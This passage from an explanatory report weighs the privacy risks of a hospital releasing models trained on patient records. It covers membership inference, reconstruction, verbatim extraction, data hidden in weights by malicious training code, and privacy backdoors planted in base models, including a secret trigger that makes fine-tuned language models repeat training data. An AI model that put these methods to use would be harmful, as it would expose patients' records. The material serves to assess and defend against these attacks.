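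| Training | Accuracy on new images | Members found | False positive rate | Flags that are right if 1% of candidates are members |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.6% | 10.2% | 0.10% | 51% |
| With measures against overfitting | 94.1% | 2.8% | 0.19% | 22% |
| The same, on a base model | 97.0% | 0.6% | 0.11% | 5% |

The safer models were also more accurate, so the hospital would not have to trade accuracy for privacy. The attacks' false positive rates also became less predictable. A real attacker has to set the cut-off using reference models, and on the better-trained models the actual rate could be far from the intended 0.1%.

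The ordinary model's loss was 71 times as high on new images as on its training images. Its accuracy was only about six points lower on new images, which would not count as overfitting by the review's standard. In the other two models, the ratio of the losses was below 2. Across 41 configurations, LiRA was more successful when this ratio was higher, and a hospital can calculate the ratio without running an attack.

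LiRA also tended to flag different images from run to run. Jebreel and Sánchez repeated the whole experiment 12 times, changing only the random seeds. At LiRA's strictest setting, only 7.6% of the images flagged in at least one run were flagged in all 12.

### The case for the most exposed patients

Carlini and colleagues use a different standard, under which an attack succeeds if it reliably identifies even a few people in a sensitive dataset, however badly it does on everyone else. Similarly, Brännvall and colleagues explain that an attack technique can count as successful under the European data protection authorities' draft guidelines on anonymisation even if it works against only one person.

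By this standard, the results in the last table don't settle the main question. They are averages over tens of thousands of images, and a few patients could be easy to identify even when the average result is close to guessing. Tobaben and colleagues found this kind of gap between average and individual risk in fine-tuned models, which the critics regard as the safer type. The patients at risk are probably those with unusual records, which a network is most likely to memorise.

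Many attackers also wouldn't need the near-certainty that the critics demand. An insurer who learns that an applicant's chance of having a disease is 50% instead of 1% may well refuse cover. Jebreel and colleagues themselves grant that uncertain results can provide leads for further investigation.

The 1% starting point is also an assumption, one that suits someone searching through strangers' scans. Someone who already suspects that a colleague went to this hospital may start from 50%, and then 84% of LiRA's flags would be right even for the safest model in the table. But LiRA would flag only about one in 180 of that model's members, so it would probably miss the colleague.

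The changes in flags between training runs offer less protection than they seem to. The startup receives only one model, which can expose people even if other training runs would not have. Jebreel and Sánchez make the same point. Their rankings were also more stable than their flags. The same 134 images were among the 500 most exposed in all 12 runs, whereas random rankings would almost certainly have put no image in the top 500 every time.

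The computing needed for an attack does little to protect fine-tuned models. The review treats an attack as computationally demanding if it needs two or more extra models, which makes sense when each takes weeks to train. But Tobaben and colleagues could train 257 reference models in less than a day on a single graphics processor, even with the more demanding of their fine-tuning methods.

The critics have a good case about the typical patient. If a hospital fine-tunes a suitable base model on tens of thousands of scans per class and takes care to avoid overfitting, an attacker will identify few of the patients whose records were used, and a flag alone will be weak evidence that a record was among them. The critics have not shown that every patient is safe, and their experiments on public images were not designed to. There is less evidence about the most exposed patients, because Tobaben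 and colleagues followed individual images in only one dataset and assumed an attacker with the exact record and plenty of similar data. Still, a hospital with a few hundred patients who all have the same stigmatised disease has little reason to rely on the averages, because its dataset is small and a single correct flag would reveal a diagnosis.

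## Can the recipient recover the records themselves?

An attacker must already have the patient's record to use membership inference. A startup that has never seen the hospital's data would need reconstruction, which recovers training records, or close copies of them, from the model. Researchers have reported many successful reconstructions, but they do not all define the term the same way.

### A typical tumour, a patient's scan or a set of proportions

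Suppose the startup says it has recovered training data from the tumour model. It might have a picture of what the model treats as a typical tumour, which is not a scan of any real patient. It might have one patient's actual scan. Or it might have worked out that 30% of the scans came from children, which describes the dataset without revealing any record in it.

Model inversion produces a picture of a typical tumour. Fredrikson, Jha and Ristenpart described a well-known version in *Model inversion attacks that exploit confidence information and basic countermeasures* (2015). The attacker starts with a meaningless image, checks the probability the model assigns to it showing a tumour, and changes the pixels little by little to raise that probability. Unlike training, this keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the image. Haim, Yehudai and colleagues tried this on two small image classifiers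 in *Reconstructing Training Data from Trained Neural Networks* (2022) and got blurry images that represented a class but matched no training image.

Model inversion is more serious when a class contains only one person than when it produces a blurry average tumour, which harms nobody. Fredrikson and his co-authors attacked a face recognition model in which each class was a named individual, so the typical example they recovered was a recognisable picture of that person.

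The attacker could try to recover an actual record by guessing records and checking each guess with membership inference. *A Theoretical Reduction From Membership Inference to Reconstruction Attacks Against Learners* (2026) proves that this can work if the test is accurate enough. For a training set of *n* records, the test's false positive rate has to be around δ²/*n*², where δ is roughly the risk of accepting a wrong record. With 1,000 records and a 10% risk, that is about one in 100 million. The strictest LiRA test in the previous section had a much higher rate, about one in 50,000. The proof also assumes that the attacker can design the distribution that the records come from. The startup cannot do that, and it cannot guess a whole scan to test.

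### When only one record is missing

*Reconstructing training data with informed adversaries* (Balle, Cherubin and Hayes, 2022) gives the attacker much more information: every training record except the one the attacker wants to recover.

For a regression, this takes only arithmetic. The earlier example predicted the length of a hospital stay from five patients:

days = −2.2 + 0.14 × age + 16.2 × condition

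Suppose the attacker has this formula and the records of patients A, B, C and E, but knows nothing about D. They first calculate how far the formula is off for each patient they know:

| Patient | Age | Predicted days | Actual days | Error | Error × age |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 3.4 | 3 | −0.4 | −16 |
| B | 50 | 4.8 | 6 | +1.2 | +60 |
| C | 60 | 6.2 | 5 | −1.2 | −72 |
| E | 50 | 21 | 21 | 0 | 0 |
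| Total | | | | −0.4 | −28 |

In a least-squares regression with a constant term, the patients' errors add up to zero, and they still add up to zero after each is multiplied by that patient's age or value for any other input. D's error must therefore be +0.4, and D's error times D's age must be +28, so D is 28 / 0.4 = 70 years old. Applying the same rule to the *condition* column shows that D does not have the rare condition. The formula predicts a stay of 7.6 days for such a patient, so the attacker adds the error of 0.4 to get D's actual stay of 8 days, which completes D's record.

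Ritchie is right that a regression coefficient mixes all the patients' values together, but an attacker who knows all the other values can recover the remaining one. Rounding makes this harder. If a hospital rounded the constant to two decimals in a regression on 5,000 patients, the sum of the errors could be off by up to 25 days, which would hide one patient's contribution. A model file normally stores far more digits than a published table, so rounding protects it less.

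Neural networks have no such formula, so Balle and his co-authors trained a second network to recover the missing record. The attacker trains many imitations of the target model, each on the known records plus a different stand-in for the missing one. The second network learns to predict the stand-in from a model's weights. The attacker then gives it the weights of the real model. The attack worked on classifiers for handwritten digits and for CIFAR-10 photographs.

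Hardly anyone has all but one of a hospital's records. A partner who supplied nearly all the data for a joint model comes closest. Assuming such an attacker is mainly useful as a worst case, because a model that withstands them also withstands anyone who knows less.

### Solving for the training images

Haim and colleagues recovered training images from a network's weights alone. They used a theoretical result about what happens when training continues after a network classifies every training image correctly.

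Consider a network that separates two classes, with a positive output for animals and a negative one for vehicles. If training continues for long enough, the weights θ approach a direction in which they satisfy

θ = λ₁*y*₁*g*₁ + λ₂*y*₂*g*₂ + … + λₙ*y*ₙ*g*ₙ

Here *y*ᵢ is the label of image *i* (+1 or −1), and *g*ᵢ is the gradient of the network's output for that image, which describes how the output responds to a small change in each weight. The multipliers λᵢ are never negative, and they are zero except for images on the margin, which the network classifies correctly but least decisively. The trained weights are therefore a sum of contributions from these images, much as a support vector machine depends only on the patients near its boundary.

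The attacker knows θ and can calculate *g* for any image. They start with candidate images of random noise, at least twice as many as they think the training set contained, and give each a multiplier. They add up the candidates' contributions, measure how far the total is from θ, and adjust the pixels and multipliers to reduce that distance. Each weight supplies one equation, and the pixel values are among the unknowns. The network for colour photographs had about 4.1 million weights, and its 500 training images had about 1.5 million pixel values, so there was plausibly enough information to determine the images.

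The attack recovered dozens of training images, slightly noisy but clearly recognisable, though under favourable conditions. The networks had three plain layers, sorted images into two classes, and trained for a million passes over 500 images, until the loss was below 0.000001. Haim and colleagues also gave the first layer unusually small starting weights, which made the reconstructions much better. The reconstructions were worse when the networks trained on more images, and the attack was harder to run on convolutional networks, the standard design for images.

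They also used the true training images to identify the successes. They ran the search 100 times with different settings, which produced about 100,000 candidate images, and picked the ones that best matched the training images. A real attacker would not have those images. An attacker could still discard candidates that were pure noise, but would find it harder to tell a faithful copy of a scan from a convincing mixture of two.

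*No Prior, No Leakage* (Refael, Smorodinsky et al., 2025) shows that such mixtures are a fundamental problem for the attack. A weighted average of two training images with the same label can often replace them both, and the equations still hold. Two false images on either side of a real one can also replace it, as long as the same neurons respond to all three. If the training images do not cover every direction in the space of possible images, the false images can be arbitrarily far from the real ones. The equations alone therefore have infinitely many solutions, and the attacker needs some prior knowledge of what the data look like.

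This is only partly reassuring, because the startup knows a lot about MRI scans. Refael and colleagues deliberately leave such knowledge out of their proofs. In their experiments, the attack worked less well when the attacker knew less about the range of possible values, but anyone who has opened a scan file knows that range. The two teams also disagree about longer training. Haim and colleagues recovered better images from networks trained for longer, while Refael and colleagues conclude that such networks are less exposed.

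Later work extended the attack without making it practical for a typical hospital model. *Deconstructing Data Reconstruction* (2023) covers more than two classes and other loss functions, with images up to 32 × 32 pixels. *Efficient Techniques for Data Reconstruction, with Finite-Width Recovery Guarantees* (2026) reports better reconstructions from wider networks in a test with 100 training points. *ImpMIA* (2025) reviews these attacks and reports that researchers have also applied them to fine-tuned models, but that all the attacks require simple models and at most a few thousand training examples.

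A rough count suggests why recovering scans from a tumour model is much harder. An MRI scan of 100 slices, each 256 × 256 pixels, has about 6.5 million values. A network with 20 million weights supplies enough equations for about three such scans, and the hospital may have trained it on thousands. The scans could still be at risk, because neighbouring pixels are so alike that a scan contains much less information than its pixel count suggests. But no one working on these attacks has recovered anything close to a full-size medical scan from a realistic classifier.

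### Getting a text model to repeat its training data

Text models are easier to attack because they produce the same kind of content as their training records. The standard test gives the model the first part of a training text (the prefix) and checks whether the model continues with the rest word for word.

A single attempt can miss text that the model would produce on another try, since text models usually choose each token partly at random. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, therefore calculate the probability of the exact continuation. For 50 tokens this is

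*p* = *p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*₅₀

where each factor is the probability of the next correct token, given everything before it. Even if every factor were 90%, *p* would be only 0.5%. The team counted a passage as extracted if *p* was at least 0.1%, or one success in a thousand attempts on average.

They tested 14 open-weight models on 200 books from Books3, an unauthorised collection of nearly 200,000 books that several developers had used for training. They chose half of the 200 at random. The other half included popular books, obscure ones, and works by authors who were suing Meta. They divided each book into overlapping 100-token passages, starting a new one every ten characters. For each passage, they gave the model the first 50 tokens as the prefix and tested it on the other 50.

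Most models had memorised little of most books. Llama 3.1 70B, a Meta model with 70 billion parameters, was the main exception. The passages the team could extract from it covered about 96% of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, practically all of *1984* and 49% of *The Alchemist*. For *The Alchemist*, the figures for two models of similar size from other developers were 4% and 6%. Even for Llama 3.1 70B, the figure was below 2% for most of the 200 books.

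The result also depends on how reliably the attacker wants the model to reproduce the text. This table gives the share of each book that lies in passages the model reproduces with at least the stated probability. All three models were trained on Books3.

| Model | Book | *p* of 1% or more | *p* of 10% or more | *p* of 50% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Harry Potter* | 90.9% | 75.4% | 43.3% |
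| Llama 1 65B | *Harry Potter* | 25.5% | 15.0% | 4.4% |
| Pythia 12B | *Harry Potter* | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.4% | 0.3% | 0.1% |

To check that the models were not just good at guessing, the researchers ran the same test on books published after the Llama models' training. Apart from copyright notices and famous quotations, no passage came close to the cut-off. They also tested Phi 4, whose developer had not trained it on whole copyrighted books, and extracted only widely copied passages, such as Bible verses.

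An attacker gains little if they need half of a book to extract the other half. So Cooper and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 70B only the opening "Mr. and Mrs. D" and had it continue from its own output. They used beam search, which keeps several possible continuations at each step and picks the most probable one at the end. The model tended to stop at the end of a chapter, so they replaced its end-of-text marker with the next chapter heading. This produced a nearly exact copy of the whole 304-page book, with a similarity score of 0.992 out of 1.

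Having the weights makes this much easier. The attacker can calculate *p* in one pass instead of thousands of queries, control how the model samples words, and remove its stop signals.

These tests can miss text that is nearly right. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) gives an example in which the exact passage had a probability of zero, but versions within five edits of it had a combined probability of 86%. One wrong digit matters in a phone number, but a paragraph about someone's psychiatric history is just as revealing with a misplaced comma.

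On average, Llama 3.1 70B had memorised only about 0.6% of the passages in Books3. The books it had memorised most of tend to be famous ones that people often quote online, whereas a discharge letter isn't on any website.

### Recovering the data used for fine-tuning

Attacks on models fine-tuned on small private datasets are a better guide for the hospital. In *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, Szep, Marin Ruiz and colleagues (2026) trained models on 26,306 real German discharge summaries to write the follow-up plan from the rest of the summary. They then gave each model the 50 tokens before a person's name and checked whether it produced the name.

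The trained models rarely produced the correct name. The main model, with one billion parameters, produced one correct name, as did the base model before training on the records. A model with eight billion parameters went from 13 correct names before training to 8 after. When the researchers also gave the name's first letter, the smaller model went from 25 correct answers to 91, but these covered only 15 different names both before and after training.

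The results look much worse if any name from the dataset counts as a success. By that measure, the smaller model scored 1,604 after fine-tuning, while the base model scored 1,940. Common German names appear in any large collection of German records, so a model can produce a patient's name without having learned it from the patient's file. However, fine-tuning raised the score of a model with three billion parameters from 945 to 4,803.

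Szep and colleagues treat their attack's results as a rough lower bound on how much training data leaks. Their setup was fairly safe, because the names appeared only in the input and the models never had to predict them. A hospital that trains a model to continue whole letters, names included, takes a bigger risk. *TRAP* (Ustaomeroglu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) finds that stopping training early helps least with rare, hard-to-predict details, as personal information tends to be.

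*Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Language Models via Infilling* (2026) shows that leakage can be worse with LLaDA-8B, a diffusion language model. This type of model can fill gaps anywhere in a text instead of only continuing from the end, so an attacker can give it the text on both sides of a missing name. After LLaDA-8B was fine-tuned for five passes over emails from the energy company Enron, between 18% and 35% of what the attacks extracted was correct, depending on the type of attack, compared with almost none before fine-tuning.

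The attacker may not need the opening words of a record either. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) prompts models with topics instead. In one test, on a seven-billion-parameter model and a set of reasoning exercises, this recovered 1.19% of the data almost word for word. At that rate, an attacker would recover about 120 letters from a set of 10,000 clinical letters.

A data holder can also lose the commercial value of its collection when a model reproduces its records only approximately. In *Extracting alignment data in open models*, Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025) studied OLMo 2, an open model whose developers published its training data. They prompted the model with only the marker that opens a user's turn in a conversation. This marker appeared only in the last stages of training, so the model generated questions and answers like those used in these stages. Few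 matched the originals word for word, but one was a multiple-choice arithmetic problem with the same question, answer and explanation as the original, and only the wrong options changed. Barbero and colleagues estimate that ordinary text matching misses at least nine tenths of such copies. When they trained a base model on the extracted examples, it recovered a meaningful part of the original model's performance. The attack requires control over the raw input, which anyone with the weights has.

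An attacker who has the weights can also train the model further, which can bring back information the model no longer gives when asked directly. In *Sleeping Secrets*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) taught models 3,000 pairs of names and email addresses from the Enron emails, then trained the models on Wikipedia text until they recalled fewer of the addresses. An attacker who received only the later model had it guess addresses for a list of names, kept the guesses the model was most confident about, and trained a small adapter on them. The attacker did not need any correct addresses. Across six models, this raised the share of correct answers on a test set of 100 pairs by 6 to 21 percentage points.

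To check whether the adapter had just taught the models how Enron addresses look, Li and colleagues added the same adapters to two versions of a model, one that had seen the test pairs and one that had not. The version that had seen them improved from 42% to 63%, and the other did not improve. The attack worked much less well when names were paired with random answers. A patient's hospital number also has no link to the patient's name, so it is probably safer from this attack than an email address built from the name.

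### Comparing the weights before and after fine-tuning

If the hospital fine-tunes a base model that the startup already has, the startup can subtract the old weights from the new ones. The difference is the sum of the corrections that the hospital's data caused during training. Two recent methods use this difference to learn about the data.

Morris, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights*, search public text for passages that would have changed the base model in a similar way. If θ₀ is the base model, θ₁ the fine-tuned one and *g*(*x*) the gradient of the loss on passage *x*, the basic score is

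score(*x*) = −*g*(*x*) · (θ₁ − θ₀)

A passage scores high if training on it would move the weights in the direction they actually moved. Many of the highest-scoring passages are near-duplicates, so the method builds a set one passage at a time and looks at the combined effect. It gets the labels it needs for the passages from the fine-tuned model.

In the main experiment, the attacker chose 1,000 out of 10,000 Wikipedia passages and trained a new classifier on them. This table compares its accuracy with that of classifiers trained on random passages and on the real data:

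| Task | Random passages | Selected passages | Real training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| AG News (four news topics) | 65.6% | 80.1% | 88.3% |
| DBPedia (14 kinds of article) | 40.2% | 59.9% | 88.0% |
| IMDB (positive or negative film reviews) | 55.2% | 63.8% | 80.9% |

On AG News, the attacker got most of the way to the real model's accuracy without seeing any of its training data. But the selected passages came from Wikipedia and were hardly closer to the private data than random ones, with a measured distance of 1.07 compared with 1.11. In a separate test, replacing all the selected passages with real training records lowered the distance to 0.685. The method finds a substitute for the dataset and does not return the private records. If some of those records are already in the pool the attacker selects from, for example because of an earlier leak, the method may help the attacker pick them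 out.

In *WARP*, Huang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) estimate how much of the training data came from each category. They create 15 intermediate models by blending the weights from before and after training in different proportions, to approximate the unknown course of training. For each intermediate model, they take sample texts from every category and measure how strongly training on them would push the weights towards the final model. A small network then turns these measurements into estimated shares.

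On average, the estimated share of a category was off by 4.6 percentage points for BERT and 10.4 for GPT-2, both older and fairly small text models. Guessing equal shares would have been off by 15.4 points. A simpler estimate, based on which sample texts the fine-tuned model predicts better than the base model, was off by 6.3 points for BERT and 14.1 for GPT-2. It was more accurate than the version of WARP without the small network on BERT, where that version was off by 8.6 points, but not on GPT-2.

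For a hospital, the categories might be diagnoses or clinics, and the share of the data in each could show a competitor what the hospital specialises in, but it would not reveal any patient's record. The attacker also needs labelled examples from the same source as the private data, and the better version of the attack needs enough of them to fine-tune dozens of practice models. The startup could not carry out this attack because it had no scans, which is why it came to the hospital.

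### Results by type of model

The amounts in this table use different measures, so they do not rank the attacks by danger.

| Model | What the attacker has | What the attacker recovers | How much |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression (worked example) | The exact coefficients and every other record | The missing record | All of it |
| Small two-class image networks (Haim and colleagues) | The weights | Noisy copies of training images | Dozens out of 500, picked out using the originals |
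| Llama 3.1 70B (Cooper and colleagues) | The weights and the 50 tokens before each passage | Book passages, word for word | About 96% of *Harry Potter*, under 2% of most books |
| One-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on discharge summaries (Szep and colleagues) | The 50 tokens before each name | People's names | One, the same as before fine-tuning |
| Seven-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on reasoning exercises (*The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning*) | Topics | Training examples, almost word for word | 1.19% |
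| Six text models that had learned name and email pairs (Li and colleagues) | The weights and the names | Email addresses | 6 to 21 percentage points more than by asking directly |
| GPT-2 news classifier (Morris and colleagues) | The weights before and after fine-tuning, and public text | Public text with a similar effect, no private records | 80% accuracy, against 88% with the real data |
| BERT text classifiers (Huang and colleagues) | The weights before and after fine-tuning, and labelled samples from the same source | The share of each category, no private records | Average error of 4.6 percentage points |

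## What if the requester wrote the training code?

The attacks described so far search an honestly trained model for whatever it happened to retain. If the startup writes the training code, it can choose what the model retains. The code runs in the hospital's sealed environment, where it can read every scan but cannot contact the outside. After training, the hospital sends out the file the code produced, and the startup can write the code so that this file contains patient records.

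Research on this kind of theft began with *Machine Learning Models that Remember Too Much* (Song, Ristenpart and Shmatikov, 2017). In its scenario, the data holder runs someone else's training code, checks the model's accuracy on test data and releases the model if the results are good. In one experiment, the researchers recovered 70% of the 10,000 training documents, without errors, from a model that sorted newsgroup posts by topic. The tampered model was 80.60% accurate, compared with 80.58% for a normally trained version.

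Accuracy stays normal because a model file has far more room than the model needs. The files in these experiments stored each weight in 32 bits, and Song and his co-authors could overwrite 18 to 22 of those bits before accuracy dropped noticeably. Morris and colleagues estimated that training itself can store about 3.6 bits per weight. If the startup overwrote 20 bits per weight, a tumour model with 20 million weights could carry 50 megabytes, enough for 25,000 clinical letters of the startup's choosing at 2,000 characters each.

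### Why some information always gets out

In an extreme example from Hur and colleagues, the startup chooses the training function *f*(*x*₁, …, *x*ₙ) = *x*₅, which returns the fifth patient's scan as the model. Even a function that outputs only whether the fifth record equals a certain value reveals something about that patient.

For complete protection, the hospital would need a training function that produces a working model from which nobody can recover any record. Hur and colleagues argue that no such function exists. A working model has to depend on the data, and the startup receives the model, so with enough models it could piece together a record. They cite earlier work on differential privacy rather than giving a proof.

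This argument shows that some information must leak, but not necessarily a whole scan. Honest training on tens of thousands of patients can reveal very little about most of them, so the hospital can still try to keep the leakage small and stop the startup from choosing what leaks.

### Ways to hide records in a model

The newsgroup model stored its documents in the low-order digits of its weights. A weight of 0.73518264 works about as well as one of 0.73500000, so the last digits can hold other data. The training code can train an ordinary model and then write compressed records into those digits.

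Other methods hide the data during training. Many training programs add a penalty to the loss, usually to discourage very large weights:

total loss = error on the labels + λ × penalty

Here λ sets how much the penalty counts. A malicious program can use a penalty that shrinks as the weights come to resemble the hidden data. In one version, a positive weight stands for a 1 and a negative weight for a 0. This stores only one bit per weight, but Song and colleagues used it to hide up to 25 photographs in a model that classified faces as male or female. The recovered pixels were off by an average of 0.15 on a brightness scale of 0 to 255, and the model's accuracy did not fall.

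The training code can also add artificial examples whose labels encode the data. For example, it might generate images of random noise and label each one "male" or "female" according to the next bit of a patient's record. No pattern connects these images to their labels, so the model has to memorise them. Even without access to the weights, the startup can later generate the same images, submit them to the model and read the record from its answers.

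Song and his co-authors recovered 17 faces this way from a gender classifier that gave only one bit per answer. Each face had 50 × 50 pixels, stored at four bits per pixel, so reading one face took 10,000 answers and reading all 17 took 170,000. The training code had added three artificial images for every real one, and the model's accuracy fell from 97.4% to 96.9%. A hospital could slow this attack considerably by limiting queries, but inspecting the weights would not help, because they look like those of a normally trained model.

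A network can also learn a second, hidden task with the same weights. In *Transpose Attack*, Amit, Levy and Mirsky (2023) trained networks that classify images when run forwards and reproduce stored images when run backwards. Running a network backwards means reversing the order of its layers and swapping the rows and columns of each table of weights. The thief chooses a class and a number, such as 472, and the network returns the 472nd stored image of that class. A reviewer who tests the model in the normal direction sees only a classifier.

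One of these networks stored all 60,000 training images of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Others stored at least 5,000 CIFAR-10 photographs in recognisable form and about 21,200 celebrity portraits from a collection called CelebA, showing 800 people. The copies became blurrier as the number of stored images grew, but some were still good enough to train new models:

| Images | Number stolen | Score of a model trained on the originals | Score of a model trained on the stolen copies |
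|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 30,000 | 98.4% | 98.2% |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 4,096 | 78.5% | 61.2% |
| CelebA portraits | about 21,000 | 65.6% | 64.3% |

The hospital could therefore lose the commercial value of its labelled collection as well as its patients' privacy. A startup that is allowed to export several models can also get better copies by dividing the images among them. Amit and colleagues estimate that good copies of the whole CelebA training set would take 10 exports, and good copies of CIFAR-10 would take 25.

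These images are tiny compared with an MRI scan, but medical scans can be hidden in a model too. *Data Exfiltration by Compression Attack* (Li, Ayache and Delingette, 2025) demonstrates this with CT and MR scans hidden in a segmentation model, which marks the outline of organs or tumours. One neural network, the encoder, shrinks each scan to a short code, and another, the decoder, rebuilds the scan from it. If the thief trains both networks beforehand and keeps the decoder outside the hospital, only the codes have to leave. An earlier version, described in *Data Stealing Attack on Medical Images* (2022), had to export the decoder as well, which gives a reviewer more to notice.

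The thief still has to get the encoder into the sealed environment. Li and his co-authors suggest the thief could present it as an ordinary base model that will improve the results. The rebuilt scans may be worse if the hospital's scans differ from those the encoder was trained on. Still, the method can reproduce detailed three-dimensional scans, unlike the reconstruction attacks on honestly trained classifiers.

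### When the requester supplies the starting model

The hospital could write the training code itself and still be at risk if it fine-tunes a base model that the startup provides. In *Privacy Backdoors*, Feng and Tramèr (2024) altered the weights of base models so that ordinary fine-tuning would record some of the training examples.

Their method relies on units in the network that stay inactive for almost every example. When a single example *x* activates such a unit, training changes the unit's weights *w* and its constant term *b* by

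change in *w* = −*η* × *c* × *x*  and  change in *b* = −*η* × *c*

where *η* is the step size and *c* is a single number. Dividing one change by the other gives *x*, the training example itself. Normally, later examples would blur this copy. Feng and Tramèr therefore set the weights so that the first correction also switches the unit off, usually for the rest of training. Each unit becomes a trap that catches one example. Someone who knows the original weights can read the example from the fine-tuned model.

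The experiments recovered dozens of fine-tuning examples from a common type of image model and a common type of text model. The traps in the image model stored smaller, greyscale versions of the pictures. A trap usually fails if the model classifies its example correctly, and the altered model's first answers are close to random guesses. About half the traps would therefore fail in a model that only distinguishes tumour from no tumour, but only one in a thousand would fail in a model with 1,000 classes. The experiments tested fine-tuning that changes every weight, but not adapters.

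By tampering with the base model, Feng and Tramèr could tell with 100% accuracy, from queries alone, whether a given example was in the fine-tuning data. The same kind of tampering also brought an attack on differentially private training close to the theoretical limit. This undermines the case for a high epsilon, sometimes above 9, which developers often accept because they assume that real attacks achieve much less than the theory allows.

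Another paper with the same main title, *Privacy Backdoors* (2024) by Wen and colleagues, alters image and text models to make later membership inference more precise. It recommends that developers publish checksums, short codes that are computed from a file and reveal any change to it. A checksum would protect the hospital from an altered copy of a well-known model, but not from a base model that the startup built itself.

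For text models, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (*Be Careful When Fine-Tuning on Open-Source LLMs*, 2025) recovered most of a fine-tuning dataset by querying the fine-tuned model. Before releasing the base model, the attacker trains it to respond to a secret instruction by repeating questions from its training data. Another company then fine-tunes the model on its own questions and answers. The model keeps the behavior the attacker trained into it, so the secret instruction now makes it repeat the company's questions.

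In a realistic test, the attack recovered up to 76.3% of 5,000 fine-tuning questions word for word, and up to 94.9% when the attacker knew which words the questions began with. To see how much the tampering contributed, Zhang and colleagues gave the same instruction to tampered and untampered versions of a model with seven billion parameters. The tampered version produced 39.6% of the questions, and the untampered one produced 9.1%. The two base models scored the same on a standard knowledge test.

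The attack depends on a training setting that the hospital can change. Several popular fine-tuning programs train the model to predict the questions as well as the answers, so it memorises both. A hospital that trains the model to predict only the answers should leak far fewer questions, but the answers might contain patient details too.

Testing a model for the planted behavior is less reliable. When the researchers used a differently worded request for training questions, the tampered model produced 26.7% of them, compared with 4.6% for the untampered one. But when they trained another model to respond to a nonsense phrase instead, the ordinary request produced only 6.2%, little more than the untampered model. More rounds of fine-tuning did not remove the behavior and could even strengthen it.

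### Checking the code and cleaning the weights

Amit and colleagues think the most effective defence against their attack is to read the training code before it runs. But a reviewer may not recognise the malicious part, because honest programs also add penalties, generate extra training images and sometimes train the same weights on several tasks. The code's author can also deliberately make it hard to read. A startup that wants to keep its code from the hospital might accept an independent reviewer sworn to secrecy, but that reviewer would find the code just as hard to judge.

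The hospital can avoid this problem by running only its own training code. The startup then chooses the type of model and its settings, and the hospital's staff do the rest. This rules out every method that needs malicious training code, as long as the hospital's own code is clean. It suits a startup that wants a standard tumour model better than one whose main asset is a new training method.

The hospital would also have to get the base model from a source it trusts and be careful with the tools it builds on. In a user study in *Don't Trust the AI Ecosystem* (Kim, Takahashi and colleagues, 2026), 93.3% of participants failed to notice data-stealing code in an open-source training tool.

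If the startup's code has already run, the hospital can try to clean the weights by replacing their low-order digits with random ones. This destroys anything stored in those digits and barely reduces accuracy. Amit and colleagues hid 1,024 images in a network in several ways, then added random noise to its weights. Noise of about 0.00000001 ruined the images stored in the digits. The images that the network had learned to reproduce when run backwards were still recognisable at 0.001, which is 100,000 times as much noise. Adding enough to erase them would have badly damaged the classifier.

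Rounding the weights has a similar weakness. It removes the last digits but leaves nearly all the signs unchanged, so data stored in the signs would survive. A thief who expects noise can also prepare for it. Li and colleagues made the codes for their medical scans resistant to noise, though this meant they could hide fewer scans.

They propose that the hospital fine-tune the finished model a little before releasing it, which can overwrite hidden data. When Amit and colleagues tried this against their own attack, the defense worked only on convolutional networks. The hospital would also need to experiment with the settings, since the wrong ones can damage a model that contains no hidden data.

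A size cap limits every method of hiding data in a model, including methods not yet invented, because a 40-megabyte file cannot hold more than 40 megabytes of data. AWS Clean Rooms ML lets the data holder set such a cap. But an ordinary image model is large enough to hold a lot of data. Hur and colleagues calculate that a model file of about 43 megabytes could carry 1,853 chest X-rays. A cap is most useful when the legitimate output is small, such as an adapter or a model with a few thousand weights.

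Hidden data sometimes leaves traces that the hospital can look for. Song and his co-authors found that malicious penalties changed the overall distribution of the weights. The hospital can notice this only if it knows what the distribution should look like for that type of model. The artificial examples left no visible trace.

Amit and colleagues developed a more specific test for networks that reproduce images when run in reverse. The hospital runs the network in reverse and searches for an input that makes it output something like the average training image. An untampered network should not be able to produce such an output. The test separated tampered from untampered networks perfectly for four of the five designs they tried and almost perfectly for the fifth. But it assumes that the network has stored many images, and the hospital would need software that can reverse any design a startup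 submits. The test also covers only one method of hiding images, and the startup can choose another.

### Letting the startup train under fixed rules

DLBox, the system that Hur and colleagues built, lets a startup use its own training code without showing it to the hospital. It checks what the code does with the records while it runs and releases the model only if the code followed three rules:

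| Stage of training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Preparing the data | Every record goes through the same changes, such as rotation or scaling |
| Computing gradients | Every gradient comes from a loss calculated in the same way for each record |
| Updating the model | Only these gradients may change the weights, and the gradients of all records must count |

The rules are based on the idea that honest training learns patterns shared by many records and doesn't need to single one out. Copying a scan into the weights breaks the rule on updates, because the copy doesn't come from a gradient. A penalty that pulls the weights towards one patient's scan breaks the rule on gradients. The rule on updates also stops the startup from training two models on data that differs by one patient and comparing them.

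DLBox enforces the rules by running the startup's code in one process and keeping the scans in another. The code can request an operation, such as scaling scan 5, but it receives only a reference to the result, never the scan data. Trusted software libraries carry out the operation. DLBox records every operation on every scan, and before training starts it checks that all the scans have the same history. It also inspects the loss function to make sure the function uses only the record it is given.

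SEV-SNP, a security feature of AMD processors, protects the virtual machine holding the scans from the cloud provider. This approach is called confidential computing. Before uploading anything, the hospital can verify remotely that the protected machine is running the genuine DLBox software. The prototype used an ordinary graphics processor that all the parties had to trust, although newer graphics processors offer this protection too.

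These protections added 4% to training time on average. The worst case was 38%, for a very small network trained on chest X-rays. For language models the average was about 2%, because most of the computation in large models runs on the graphics processor and DLBox's checks run elsewhere. While the startup is still testing its code, each operation takes about three milliseconds longer.

Hur and colleagues estimated how many recognisable images a thief could get out with one exported model under increasingly strict requirements:

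| What the hospital requires | CIFAR-10 (60,000 images) | Chest X-rays (15,000 images) |
|---|---|---|
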